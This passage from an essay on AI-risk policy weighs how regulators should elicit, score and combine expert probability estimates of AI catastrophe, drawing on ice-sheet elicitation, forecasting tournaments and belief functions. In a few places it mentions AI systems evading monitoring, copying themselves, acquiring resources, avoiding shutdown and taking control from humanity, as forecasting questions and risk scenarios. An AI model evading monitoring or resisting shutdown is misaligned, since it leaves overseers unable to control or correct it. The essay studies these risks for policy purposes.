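The team then added the other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of seawater as it warms. With 5 °C of warming, the 95th percentile for the total rise by 2100 was 238 cm. Bamber and colleagues concluded that coastal planners should consider a rise of more than two metres.

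The weights can change the answer a lot. When the team reanalysed the answers of nine experts from the earlier study, equal weights gave an average rise of 615 mm by 2100 with 3 °C of warming. Performance weights, which kept only two of the nine, gave about 335 mm. In the 2019 study, the cut-off with the best combined score would also have left two experts, but the team chose a lower one so that more experts received weight. This choice makes sense for a regulator who wants to cover the range of informed views. EPA's task force would also want to see the answers of the 14 who got no weight.

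Even these specialists misread some of the questions. The team dropped answers from two experts who had misunderstood a definition or a baseline. Four others had counted all the ice that flows into the sea, including ice that was already below the waterline and so doesn't raise sea level. One of the four was heavily weighted, so the team corrected that expert's figures. Since glaciologists misunderstood "discharge" after a group discussion, AI researchers are likely to differ over what "disempowerment" means.

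Bamber and colleagues also asked how the extremes were connected, for example how likely extreme melting in Greenland was if the flow of ice into the sea there was also extreme. Allowing for such connections raised the estimates by about 15%. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in an AI risk model also needs to know how those steps are connected.

The ice-sheet projections remain unconfirmed. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study with simulated experts and gave them observations made after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28%. This drop may mean the human estimates were somewhat high, but GPT-5.1's estimates were already well below them before it received the new observations.

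### What AI catastrophe lacks

If an ice sheet lost ten times as much ice as it does today, its size would still depend on melting, snowfall and sliding. Ice-sheet experts suspect that new instabilities could speed up the loss, but they can test their understanding on glaciers that people have already measured. Nobody has measured a small case of AI systems taking control from humanity. People have measured test scores, accidents and cybercrime, but they disagree about whether any of these can test judgments about AI catastrophe in the way that Icelandic glaciers can test judgments about Antarctica.

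Extinction is also a single event that either happens or doesn't, whereas Cooke's intervals require a quantity measured in units such as millimetres or dollars. For some AI questions, organisers could ask about the number of deaths or the financial losses, as Murray and colleagues do for cybercrime. They could also use a different rule to score experts on yes-or-no questions.

The most serious gap concerns small probabilities. Seed questions in the classical model test an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so they provide almost no evidence of whether she can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Published estimates of extinction risk differ in this kind of way.

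### Could a track record expose inflated small probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't fill this gap. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F knows every true probability and reports it. G also knows them but never reports less than 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%.

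They ask how many questions each forecaster must answer before F has a 95% chance of a better average score. The answer is about a hundred million under the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened) and about a trillion under the Brier score (which uses the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome). They conclude that a habit of overestimating small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

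These numbers apply only if F and G answer different questions. The two would give the same answers to 99% of questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck, such as who got the easier questions. If both answered the same questions, even a small difference in skill would show up after far fewer of them.

No source we know of does the calculation for a shared set of questions, so what follows is our own. Let ε be G's lowest forecast, here 0.01, and let p be the true probability of an event. The two forecasts differ only when p is below ε. If the event then doesn't happen, F scores better by about ε − p. If it does happen, F scores worse by ln(ε/p). Averaged over all questions, the difference in their scores has

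mean ≈ ∫₀^ε [(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)] dp = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4

variance ≈ ∫₀^ε p [ln(ε/p)]² dp = ε²/4

For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the average lead must be 1.645 times its standard error. The number of questions needed is therefore

N ≈ 1.645² × variance / mean² ≈ 10.8/ε²

When ε is 0.01, N is about 108,000. If every event has a true probability below 1%, both the mean and the variance become ε/4, and N falls to 10.8/ε, or about 1,080.

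These two results rely on the normal approximation, which treats the total difference as bell-shaped. The approximation is rough here because so few of the events that matter occur. Only about 1,080 of the 108,000 questions have true probabilities below 1%, and only about five of those events happen. If we treat the number that happen as a Poisson count, F is ahead about 93% of the time, and reaching 95% takes somewhat more questions.

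| Questions that F and G answer | Normal approximation | Poisson count |
|---|---|---|
| Different sets, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate it | About 100 million each | – |
| Different sets, our calculation | About 2 billion each | – |
| Same set, true probabilities from 0 to 100% | 108,000 | 137,000 |
| Same set, all true probabilities below 1% | 1,080 | 1,370 |

The second row is higher than the first because Narayanan and Kapoor wanted only an order of magnitude and left out constant factors, so their number is, if anything, too low for the set-up they describe. That set-up also fits some real comparisons, such as one between a forecaster with a record on elections and another with a record on epidemics. But an organiser can give both forecasters the same questions. Comparing them by Brier score then takes only about 80,000 questions by the normal approximation, instead of a trillion.

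Large exaggerations are even easier to catch. If 300 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. So if someone gives 1% to each of 300 such events and none happens, that is evidence that the forecasts were too high. For someone who always says 3%, about 100 events are enough. Confirming a very low probability is much harder. The same test would need about 300,000 events, none of which happened, to rule out a chance as high as one in 100,000, so a forecaster who says "one in a million" can't easily show that the number is right.

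Statisticians share some of Narayanan and Kapoor's worry. Standard scoring rules may give too little weight to extremes (*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, 2025), and rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score (*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). One remedy is to test the extremes separately, using tools such as those in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024). The last row of the table shows how much that can save.

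### What the smaller numbers make possible

A test with 1,400 questions is a lot of work but not absurd. At one minute per answer, it would take an expert about 23 hours. Organisers could ask how likely each of several hundred banks is to fail this year, or how likely each of several hundred regions is to have a major earthquake. They would have to choose the questions before anyone knew the outcomes, because a test made up of past disasters would reward people who always predict disaster.

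A real test would probably need more questions than the calculation suggests. Neither forecaster would know the true probabilities, so both would make other mistakes that hide the difference between them. Events are also connected. A financial crisis can cause fifty banks to fail at once, and those fifty failures then provide little more evidence of a forecaster's skill than one failure would.

Such a test would also identify people whose answers change greatly with the question's format, as the college graduates' answers did in the follow-up to the 2022 tournament. Such people would probably do badly on questions about bank failures and earthquakes too, and a regulator could exclude them or train them first.

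Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic score encourages people to inflate small risks. The penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is unlimited, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of their range to protect their score. But suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her best expected score comes from reporting the average, 0.505%. This is far above the lower figure, but it isn't inflated, because across many cases like hers the event would happen about 0.5% of the time.

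The arithmetic alone doesn't show that inflated small probabilities are undetectable, but Narayanan and Kapoor list it as only one of three obstacles, along with the long wait for answers and the lack of similar past events. Tournaments have tried to get around the wait with reciprocal scoring, but the lack of similar events remains. Someone who does well on 1,400 questions about banks and earthquakes has shown that she doesn't exaggerate those risks. She may still be badly wrong about whether people can control a superintelligent AI, because that requires knowledge those questions didn't test.

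### Does good judgment carry over?

Some evidence suggests that good judgment is a fairly general skill. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave superforecasters several tasks unlike the geopolitical questions they were known for. In one, they turned phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible" in imaginary intelligence reports into numbers. In another, they worked out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, given how common the disease is and how often the test is wrong. The superforecasters did as well as or better than ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on every kind of task.

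Part of the elite forecasters' advantage may have come from practice. They had worked in teams, while the ordinary forecasters in the study had worked alone, without training in probability. More importantly for AI, the mammogram problem contains all the information needed to solve it. Someone who reasons well from the information given may do no better than anyone else when the crucial information doesn't exist.

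Mellers and colleagues also cite research finding that experts predict well when their field gives them regular, clear feedback and many chances to learn, as it does for weather forecasters, bookmakers and professional bridge players. AI catastrophe gives no such feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) likewise say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk poorly because feedback on accuracy is slow and near-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

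The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-range risk.

Even comparing forecasters on ordinary questions can be contentious. *The copier line* describes a dispute from the summer of 2026 about ForecastBench, a test of AI and human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had caught up with superforecasters. The Institute valued the questions drawn from prediction markets most, because they call for judgment about novel, one-off events. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, while the AI models kept improving. To compare two forecasters fairly, an organiser needs to ask them the same questions at the same time.

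### Hickman's case for giving numbers anyway

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that these probabilities are useful even without proof of skill. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims about the future, for example when they call a risk "negligible". Unlike such words, numbers let a reader see how much two people disagree.

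Hickman's main example is a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. She imagines a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives the attack a 1% chance and would raise his estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The worrier gives it an 80% chance and would move only to 10.2%. Observers can learn something from the two forecasts without waiting for a catastrophe, because they can see whether the attack happens.

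The sceptic's numbers can't all be right, though. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand, the attack alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000. That is ten times his original estimate of the total risk. The inconsistency supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible and that a big cyberattack would worry him. An interviewer could check any expert's answers in this way without knowing anything about the future.

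Hickman also defends forecasts of events with few precedents. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% in mid-December and 45% in late January. It jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasters combining scattered evidence, but it is one success, chosen afterwards by someone who works for the site. The forecasters could also watch troops gathering at the border, and wars between neighbours have happened many times.

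Her reply shows that probabilities help people argue clearly and notice when they have changed their minds. It doesn't show whether the sceptic or the worrier is right, and a regulator who restricts AI because of the worrier's 10% needs a reason to prefer that figure to the sceptic's. Hickman offers one reason, writing that perhaps we shouldn't trust someone who says AI is all hype if the pace of AI progress consistently surprises them.

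### AI milestones as seed questions

Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree with her. They support forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, and accept that someone who predicted past milestones well will probably predict future ones well. Milestones could therefore serve as seed questions. They concern AI, and many resolve within a year or two.

One difficulty is finding meaningful milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. The question defined matching human intelligence as doing well on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition made the question nearly irrelevant to policy. Exams are easy to mark, which makes them convenient seed questions,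 but someone who forecasts exam results well may know little about what AI systems will do in other settings.

Test results also cover only part of what would have to happen for a catastrophe. In Carlsmith's model, they are mainly evidence about the first step, whether anyone can build powerful systems that make and carry out plans. Seed questions about test scores would therefore leave out the last three steps, the steps that made the superforecasters' overall estimate lower than Carlsmith's.

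Better seed questions would concern control and how people respond to early failures. Organisers could ask how many of the next 20 AI systems to go through outside testing will try to evade monitoring, or how many days AI companies will take, on average, to report their next ten serious incidents. They could also ask how much money criminals will steal with the help of AI next year. These questions have numerical answers, so experts could give ranges and the organisers could score them by Cooke's method. *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 case study by the Forecasting Research Institute, addresses the related task of finding near-term questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk.

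If an expert's ranges keep missing the truth on questions with known answers, a regulator has good reason to give her less weight on the harder ones, but the regulator learns less if she does well. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on questions with known answers as a test that their simulated experts, like any reliable estimator, must pass, but not as proof that an estimator is right about quantities nobody can observe.

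The classical model could work about as well for damage from AI-assisted crime over the next year as it does for volcanoes, because each year's losses would test the experts on nearly the same question. But even the best seed questions would differ from the question of extinction by 2100 much more than Iceland's glaciers differ from Antarctica's.

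## How should a regulator treat experts who disagree a hundredfold?

If nobody can show that they judge the risk of extinction better than others, a regulator can't settle a dispute by listening only to the best judge. Suppose one well-informed person puts the risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. Many officials would want someone to combine these into one number, since EPA's task force observes that decision-makers often want "a single unambiguous result".

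### Do the standards require agreement?

Regulators' standards for expert judgment don't require the experts to agree. The task force writes that consensus among experts is "not always possible or desirable", and asks organisers to report how far the experts agreed and why they differed. A 2016 draft of EFSA's guidance on uncertainty says assessors must state the range of possible outcomes and how probable they are, which a panel can do without agreeing.

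According to *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, many disciplines treat variation between experts as a sign of bias and try to reduce it, but studies of medical treatments expect it because patients differ. A doctor in Glasgow and a doctor in Naples could report different recovery rates and both be right. This explanation doesn't apply to people who disagree about AI catastrophe, because their estimates all concern the same planet. Still, pushing them to agree could hide real doubt. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which concerns two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than official consensus documents suggest.

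EPA's task force would start by asking why the judgments differ. An expert may have missed evidence or misread the question, and the organisers can fix either by asking again. Other differences are harder to resolve because experts trust different kinds of evidence. Epidemiologists tend to trust data on human populations and distrust animal experiments, while toxicologists may do the opposite. The task force thinks understanding such a difference can be more useful than any average of the judgments.

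It also suggests comparing the gap between the experts with each expert's own uncertainty. If one engineer gives a bridge another 20 to 40 years and a second gives it 25 to 45, averaging their answers is sensible. If the first says 2 to 4 years and the second says 40 to 60, the average is about 26 years, which neither believes. They probably disagree about whether the steel has cracked, so someone should inspect it.

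The task force thinks combining experts' answers into one figure may be reasonable when estimating a project's cost or the expected value of an action, but it may be better to keep them separate when choosing research or assessing the health benefits of a proposed rule.

### What averaging does to 0.1% and 20%

A simple average of the two estimates is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a much lower figure:

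√(1/999 × 1/4) ≈ 0.0158, which is a probability of about 1.6%

The experts haven't changed their minds, but one formula gives a risk six times as high as the other.

As the example of the unlabelled tins showed, a regulator should use the simple average to calculate expected harm when both experts are equally likely to be right. The geometric mean of the experts' odds handles new evidence better. If a discovery doubles both experts' odds, their geometric mean also doubles, but the simple average rises only to 16.8%, short of the 18.3% it would reach if its own odds doubled.

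However, the geometric mean depends heavily on how small the sceptic's number is. If the sceptic says one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the result falls from 1.6% to 0.0016%, and if the sceptic says zero, the result is zero. The simple average stays at about 10% in all three cases. Few people can reliably tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, so a regulator shouldn't use a formula that relies on the difference.

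The simple average has its own weakness, because it depends on whom the organisers invite. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 20%, the average is 2.1%. It rises to 18% if nine of the ten say 20% and the other says 0.1%. Organisers could get almost any average in between by inviting different people.

Experts can also combine their views through discussion, as in the Sheffield method, one of the three procedures in EFSA's guidance. *Why the racing industry and equestrian disciplines need to implement population pharmacokinetics* recommends EFSA's approach for resolving disputes between experts. It describes the goal as a result that a neutral observer could accept as representing the experts' deliberations. One study has tested how much discussion can reduce disagreement about AI catastrophe.

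### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Karger and colleagues found that four months of debate in the 2022 tournament hardly moved either side. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with one another enough, or had never properly understood the other side's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes that study.

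The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. The other 11 recruits were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended or approved them.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended sessions where they could question specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Most of these would have answers by 2030. The participants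 and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them.

After all this, the groups were still far apart:

| Chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.1% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned group, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% |
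| Concerned group, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, so the debate itself may have changed even fewer minds than the table suggests. Five sceptics went up and four went down. (A tenth had only corrected a typo.)

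This stubbornness may not be unique to AI. When researchers asked scholars in other adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*.

Combining all 22 final answers in the table gives a mean of about 12% and a median of 2.2%. The median is halfway between the highest answer from a sceptic and the lowest from a concerned participant. Neither figure estimates what AI experts in general believe, because the organisers chose two groups of equal size that disagreed.

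### Is it 20% against 0.12%, or 25% against 0.1%?

This study's abstract gives the medians from the end of the study, 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. Lohn gives the medians from its start, 25% and 0.1%, hence the 250-fold difference. Both pairs are correct and come from the same people answering the same question. A regulator should normally quote the later pair, because by then the participants had heard the other side.

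Lohn also calls the event "extinction" in places, but the study's definition included both extinction and a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It didn't include a future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of machines. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader called the focus on extinction confusing because they thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. One concerned participant had lowered their estimate partly because they now thought an AI takeover was more likely than a catastrophe as the study defined it.

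### What divided them

Of the reasons EPA lists for disagreement, misunderstanding seems to explain little here. At the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as that group did itself, though a few participants still felt misunderstood.

Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. One of the questions whose answer would narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, on average. Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a more than 10% chance of soon seeing evidence that raises their estimate above 1%, because that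 chance alone would put today's estimate above 0.1%.

The groups' answers to other questions are more revealing:

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI do humanity severe harm in the next 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |
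| When will AI replace humans as the main force shaping the future? | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups agree that very capable AI is coming this century, but their forecasts of when it will take over from humans are 405 years apart. Their disagreement also depends on how the outcome is defined. The ratio between their estimates fell from about 170 to 32 when the question was about killing 60% of humanity. They nearly agreed about severe harm over 1,000 years, but that question had a later deadline and also included outcomes such as very low well-being, so we can't tell which change narrowed the gap.

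Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups reason differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. This difference resembles the split between epidemiologists and toxicologists, and another eight weeks of calls probably wouldn't remove it.

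The study can't show whether the disagreement comes from training, temperament or peers. All the concerned participants were specialists and nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters, so we can't separate a person's views from their profession. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because people expect trusted peers to have learned something new. Even so, eleven people who follow one another's thinking provide less evidence than eleven who reached their views independently.

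### Recording ignorance separately

In May 2026, Lohn proposed that experts give more than a probability. They should also say how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever remains is ignorance. Lohn writes the answers as three numbers that add up to one:

C (evidence for catastrophe) + N (evidence against) + I (ignorance) = 1

Belief = C

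Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

For the half-hidden die, the numbers for rolling a star are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief in a star is therefore 1/6, or 17%, and its Plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6, or 67%.

Lohn illustrates the idea with a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports an 80% Belief that he did it. But the 20% chance that she is unreliable isn't evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness can still accuse the right person.

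The specialists on flame retardants wanted something similar. They complained that they could tick "very low confidence" but not "I don't know", and considered the distinction very important. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* points out that standard elicitation assumes probabilities can capture what an expert knows, and that work in decision theory has shown this is not always true.

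### Two experts at 15% and 20%

Lohn's main example combines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Suppose first that neither has any ignorance, so the remaining 85% and 80% count as evidence against. Multiplying their numbers gives three results:

both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

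Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 4.2%. Under Yager's rule, the analyst adds the conflict to ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%.

Lohn repeats the calculation with other assumptions about what the experts meant:

| Assumption | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
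| The experts have no ignorance | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The experts have no ignorance | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Everything left over is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Each is 30% reliable, and both read the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

(Logarithmic pooling is a kind of geometric averaging. When there is no ignorance and both experts get equal weight, it gives the same answer as the geometric mean of the odds.)

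Combining the estimates of two experts who nearly agreed, at 15% and 20%, has produced a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming. Most of it comes from the analyst guessing what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%, so someone should at least ask them.

Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure, because it assumes that the experts have independent evidence and, when neither expert reserves any weight for ignorance, it amounts to starting from even odds. An expert who starts there and ends up at 15% must have found evidence against catastrophe, and two such experts reinforce each other. If both experts instead started from 1%, and independent evidence raised them to 15% and 20%, each has found evidence *for* catastrophe, and combining it by Bayes' theorem gives about 81%. A regulator who knows only the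 two final estimates can't tell which calculation is right.

The rules are no more helpful when experts disagree a hundredfold. Suppose one expert says 0.1%, another says 20%, and neither assigns any probability to ignorance. Dempster's rule combines these into 0.025%, a quarter of the lower estimate. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.02% and a Plausibility of 20%. That range reflects the disagreement, but an official would learn nearly as much from the two original estimates.

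### When no evidence against means certainty

Lohn also gives a formula for turning the three numbers back into a probability:

p = C / (C + N)

The formula correctly gives one in three for the die. But suppose an expert has a little evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance, such as C = 0.001, N = 0 and I = 0.999. The formula then gives 0.001/0.001, a probability of 1, even though the expert admits to knowing almost nothing. If the expert has no evidence either way, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

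The problem affects Lohn's own example. If the remainder counts as ignorance, the two experts have C = 0.15 and C = 0.20, with N = 0 for both, so the formula gives each a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would avoid certainty, but it would give the expert with C = 0.001 a probability of about 50%, which is hardly better. Regulators should ask experts for a probability directly and never calculate it this way.

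Lohn uses the same formula to show that the sceptics and the concerned group could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only in their evidence against it and their ignorance. But Lohn acknowledges that the two groups' arguments suggest they also differ about the evidence for catastrophe. They even disagree about what counts as evidence. A concerned participant might include a theoretical argument in C, while a sceptic might leave it out and call the matter unknown. Their three numbers would then differ, but a reader couldn't tell why from the numbers alone.

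The sides of a die are also easy to count, but nobody knows how many unforeseen outcomes AI could have. If an expert says that her ignorance is 70%, no later event could show that it was really 50%. The usual scoring rules need a single probability, so a regulator couldn't use them to test an expert's Belief and Plausibility. Lohn concedes that experts have had more practice with probabilities and may be more accurate with them, but argues that the main aim is to think and communicate more clearly.

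The two extra questions are worth asking for that aim. An expert who says "20%, and I have strong evidence" tells an official something different from one who says "20%, but I'm mostly guessing". A regulator can record both answers, in words if necessary, without using any of the formulas for combining them.

### What to put in front of an official

An official should see each expert's estimate and reasons, as EPA's task force recommends, and also what would change each side's mind. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also calls for judgments that reflect each expert's own uncertainty. EPA's task force cites research showing that people understand frequencies more easily than decimals, especially when every frequency is out of the same total.

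For the 2023 study, the summary might look like this:

Researchers asked 22 people how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a near-permanent collapse by 2100. They chose people who disagreed, so the results don't show how common each view is. The median answer was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among concerned participants. The sceptics' answers were all 2% or lower, and the concerned participants' were all 2.4% or higher. The median of all 22 answers is about 2% and the mean is about 12%, but neither is a consensus, and the researchers did not ask how much of each estimate was guesswork. Both groups expect AI to surpass people at most economically valuable thinking this century. They disagree about how soon it would become far more capable than people, whether it would develop goals that threaten us, whether it could kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Real demonstrations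 of dangerous behaviour would make the sceptics more worried, and several years of progress without any would reassure the concerned group.

The official can then check whether the decision depends on who is right. One sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, because both were "too damn high". If a safety test would be worth its cost at a risk of 0.1%, the official has a reason to require it whichever side's median forecast is right. If the test is worth its cost only above 5%, the official has to decide which side to believe and explain why.

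## What may a regulator do with estimates that fall short?

An estimate too weak to support a ban can still be good enough to support a research grant. EPA's task force wants better elicitation as the stakes rise, but an official also has to decide which of the checklist's tests to insist on, based on what the estimate is for.

| Use | What the official has to know | Tests that matter most |
|---|---|---|
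| Deciding that a question deserves study | Whether informed people see a real danger, and why | Relevant knowledge, published reasons |
| Ranking risks | Whether one risk is larger than another | One clear definition of harm, the same evidence for every expert, a wide range of views |
| Setting a limit on risk that triggers duties | Whether the risk is above or below a fixed number | All of them, plus evidence of calibration |
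| Weighing a rule's costs against its benefits | How much the rule would lower the risk | All of them, for two estimates, one with the rule and one without |

### Studying, ranking and setting limits

The standard for estimates can be lowest when an agency is deciding whether to study a question. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the agency loses only what it spent on the study, say $5 million. Grace's survey is good enough for this purpose, since the case for a study would be much the same if the median were 0.5% instead of 5%. Written reasons are more useful here than a precise median, because the agency can use them to decide what to investigate.

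A ranking of risks can be right even when the individual estimates are badly wrong. If every expert on a panel overestimates every risk threefold, the order stays the same. But the order means little if the definition of harm differs from one risk to the next, or if different people estimate each risk. The 2022 tournament is therefore better suited to ranking than a survey about AI alone, because the same people forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear war and other threats.

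The British government ranks threats by likelihood and impact in its National Security Risk Assessment. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than one in 100,000 a year. The tournament's medians for extinction caused by AI by 2030, spread evenly over the years, come to about one in 8 million a year for superforecasters and one in 40,000 a year for AI experts. An official would therefore include AI extinction in the assessment if they trusted the AI experts but not if they trusted the superforecasters.

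The floor is a limit, and applying a limit requires a much more accurate estimate than ranking risks does, because a tenfold error can put a risk on the wrong side of the limit. The claim by Saeri and colleagues that a 10% chance of catastrophe is intolerable has the same problem.

Officials can avoid it by setting the limit on something they can measure. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic assessments with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet whatever the probability of failure. A building code may similarly require a second staircase regardless of how likely a fire is in that particular building.

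The European Union's AI Act has a limit of this kind. It presumes that an AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk", and it gives the model's maker extra duties. Regulators can apply this rule without a probability of extinction, but the limit could still be in the wrong place. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the limit within a few years.

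Limits based on what a system can do probably track danger more closely than limits based on computing power, but they are harder to check. Mengesha and colleagues note that AI companies' published thresholds for dangerous capabilities differ substantially, and that no one can reliably confirm that a system has crossed one. Touzet and colleagues add that AI systems are too opaque for developers to give the firm guarantees that other industries can.

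### The difference a rule would make

To weigh a rule's costs against its benefits, an agency has to estimate how much the rule would change the risk. In the simplest case,

net benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × H − K

Here p₀ is the probability of the catastrophe without the rule, p₁ is the probability with it, H is the harm measured in money, and K is the cost of the rule. A published p(doom) is at best an estimate of p₀, and it may not be even that, because most forecasters don't state what they assume governments will do.

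A larger total risk doesn't always make a rule more worthwhile. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people:

| Case | Without the rule | With the rule | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large risk, weak rule | 10% | 9.9% | 1,000 |
| Small risk, strong rule | 1% | 0.5% | 5,000 |

An official who knew only the totals would have put the effort into the wrong rule.

The total is still useful as a ceiling, because no rule can remove more risk than there is. OMB's Circular A-4 suggests a break-even calculation for benefits that an agency can't quantify, and the same approach works here. Say a testing rule costs $1 billion a year, and the agency values each of the million lives at $10 million, so that H is $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability by more than

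$1 billion / $10 trillion = 1 in 10,000

If every credible estimate of the yearly risk is below one in 10,000, preventing this catastrophe can't justify the rule. If the risk is one in 1,000, the rule has to remove at least a tenth of it. Experts could discuss whether testing would do that, and they might agree on the answer even if they disagreed about the total risk.

The calculation becomes less useful as the disaster gets bigger. For a disaster that kills 800 million people, the rule's benefits equal its costs if it lowers the yearly risk by one in 8 million, and nobody can judge whether a testing rule does so. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the case of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited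 loss because it also prevents all future lives, any chance of reducing the risk outweighs everything else a government does.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would have drastic implications, such as considering a halt to AI development, and that it would be very unwise to act on such poorly supported numbers. The warning is fair, but a 1% risk doesn't by itself justify a halt, which makes sense only if it would lower the risk by enough to outweigh what people would lose. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, the risk with restrictions (p₁) is larger than the risk without them (p₀), and raising the estimate of p₀ from 1% to 10% doesn't strengthen the case for restrictions.

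### What would happen without the rule?

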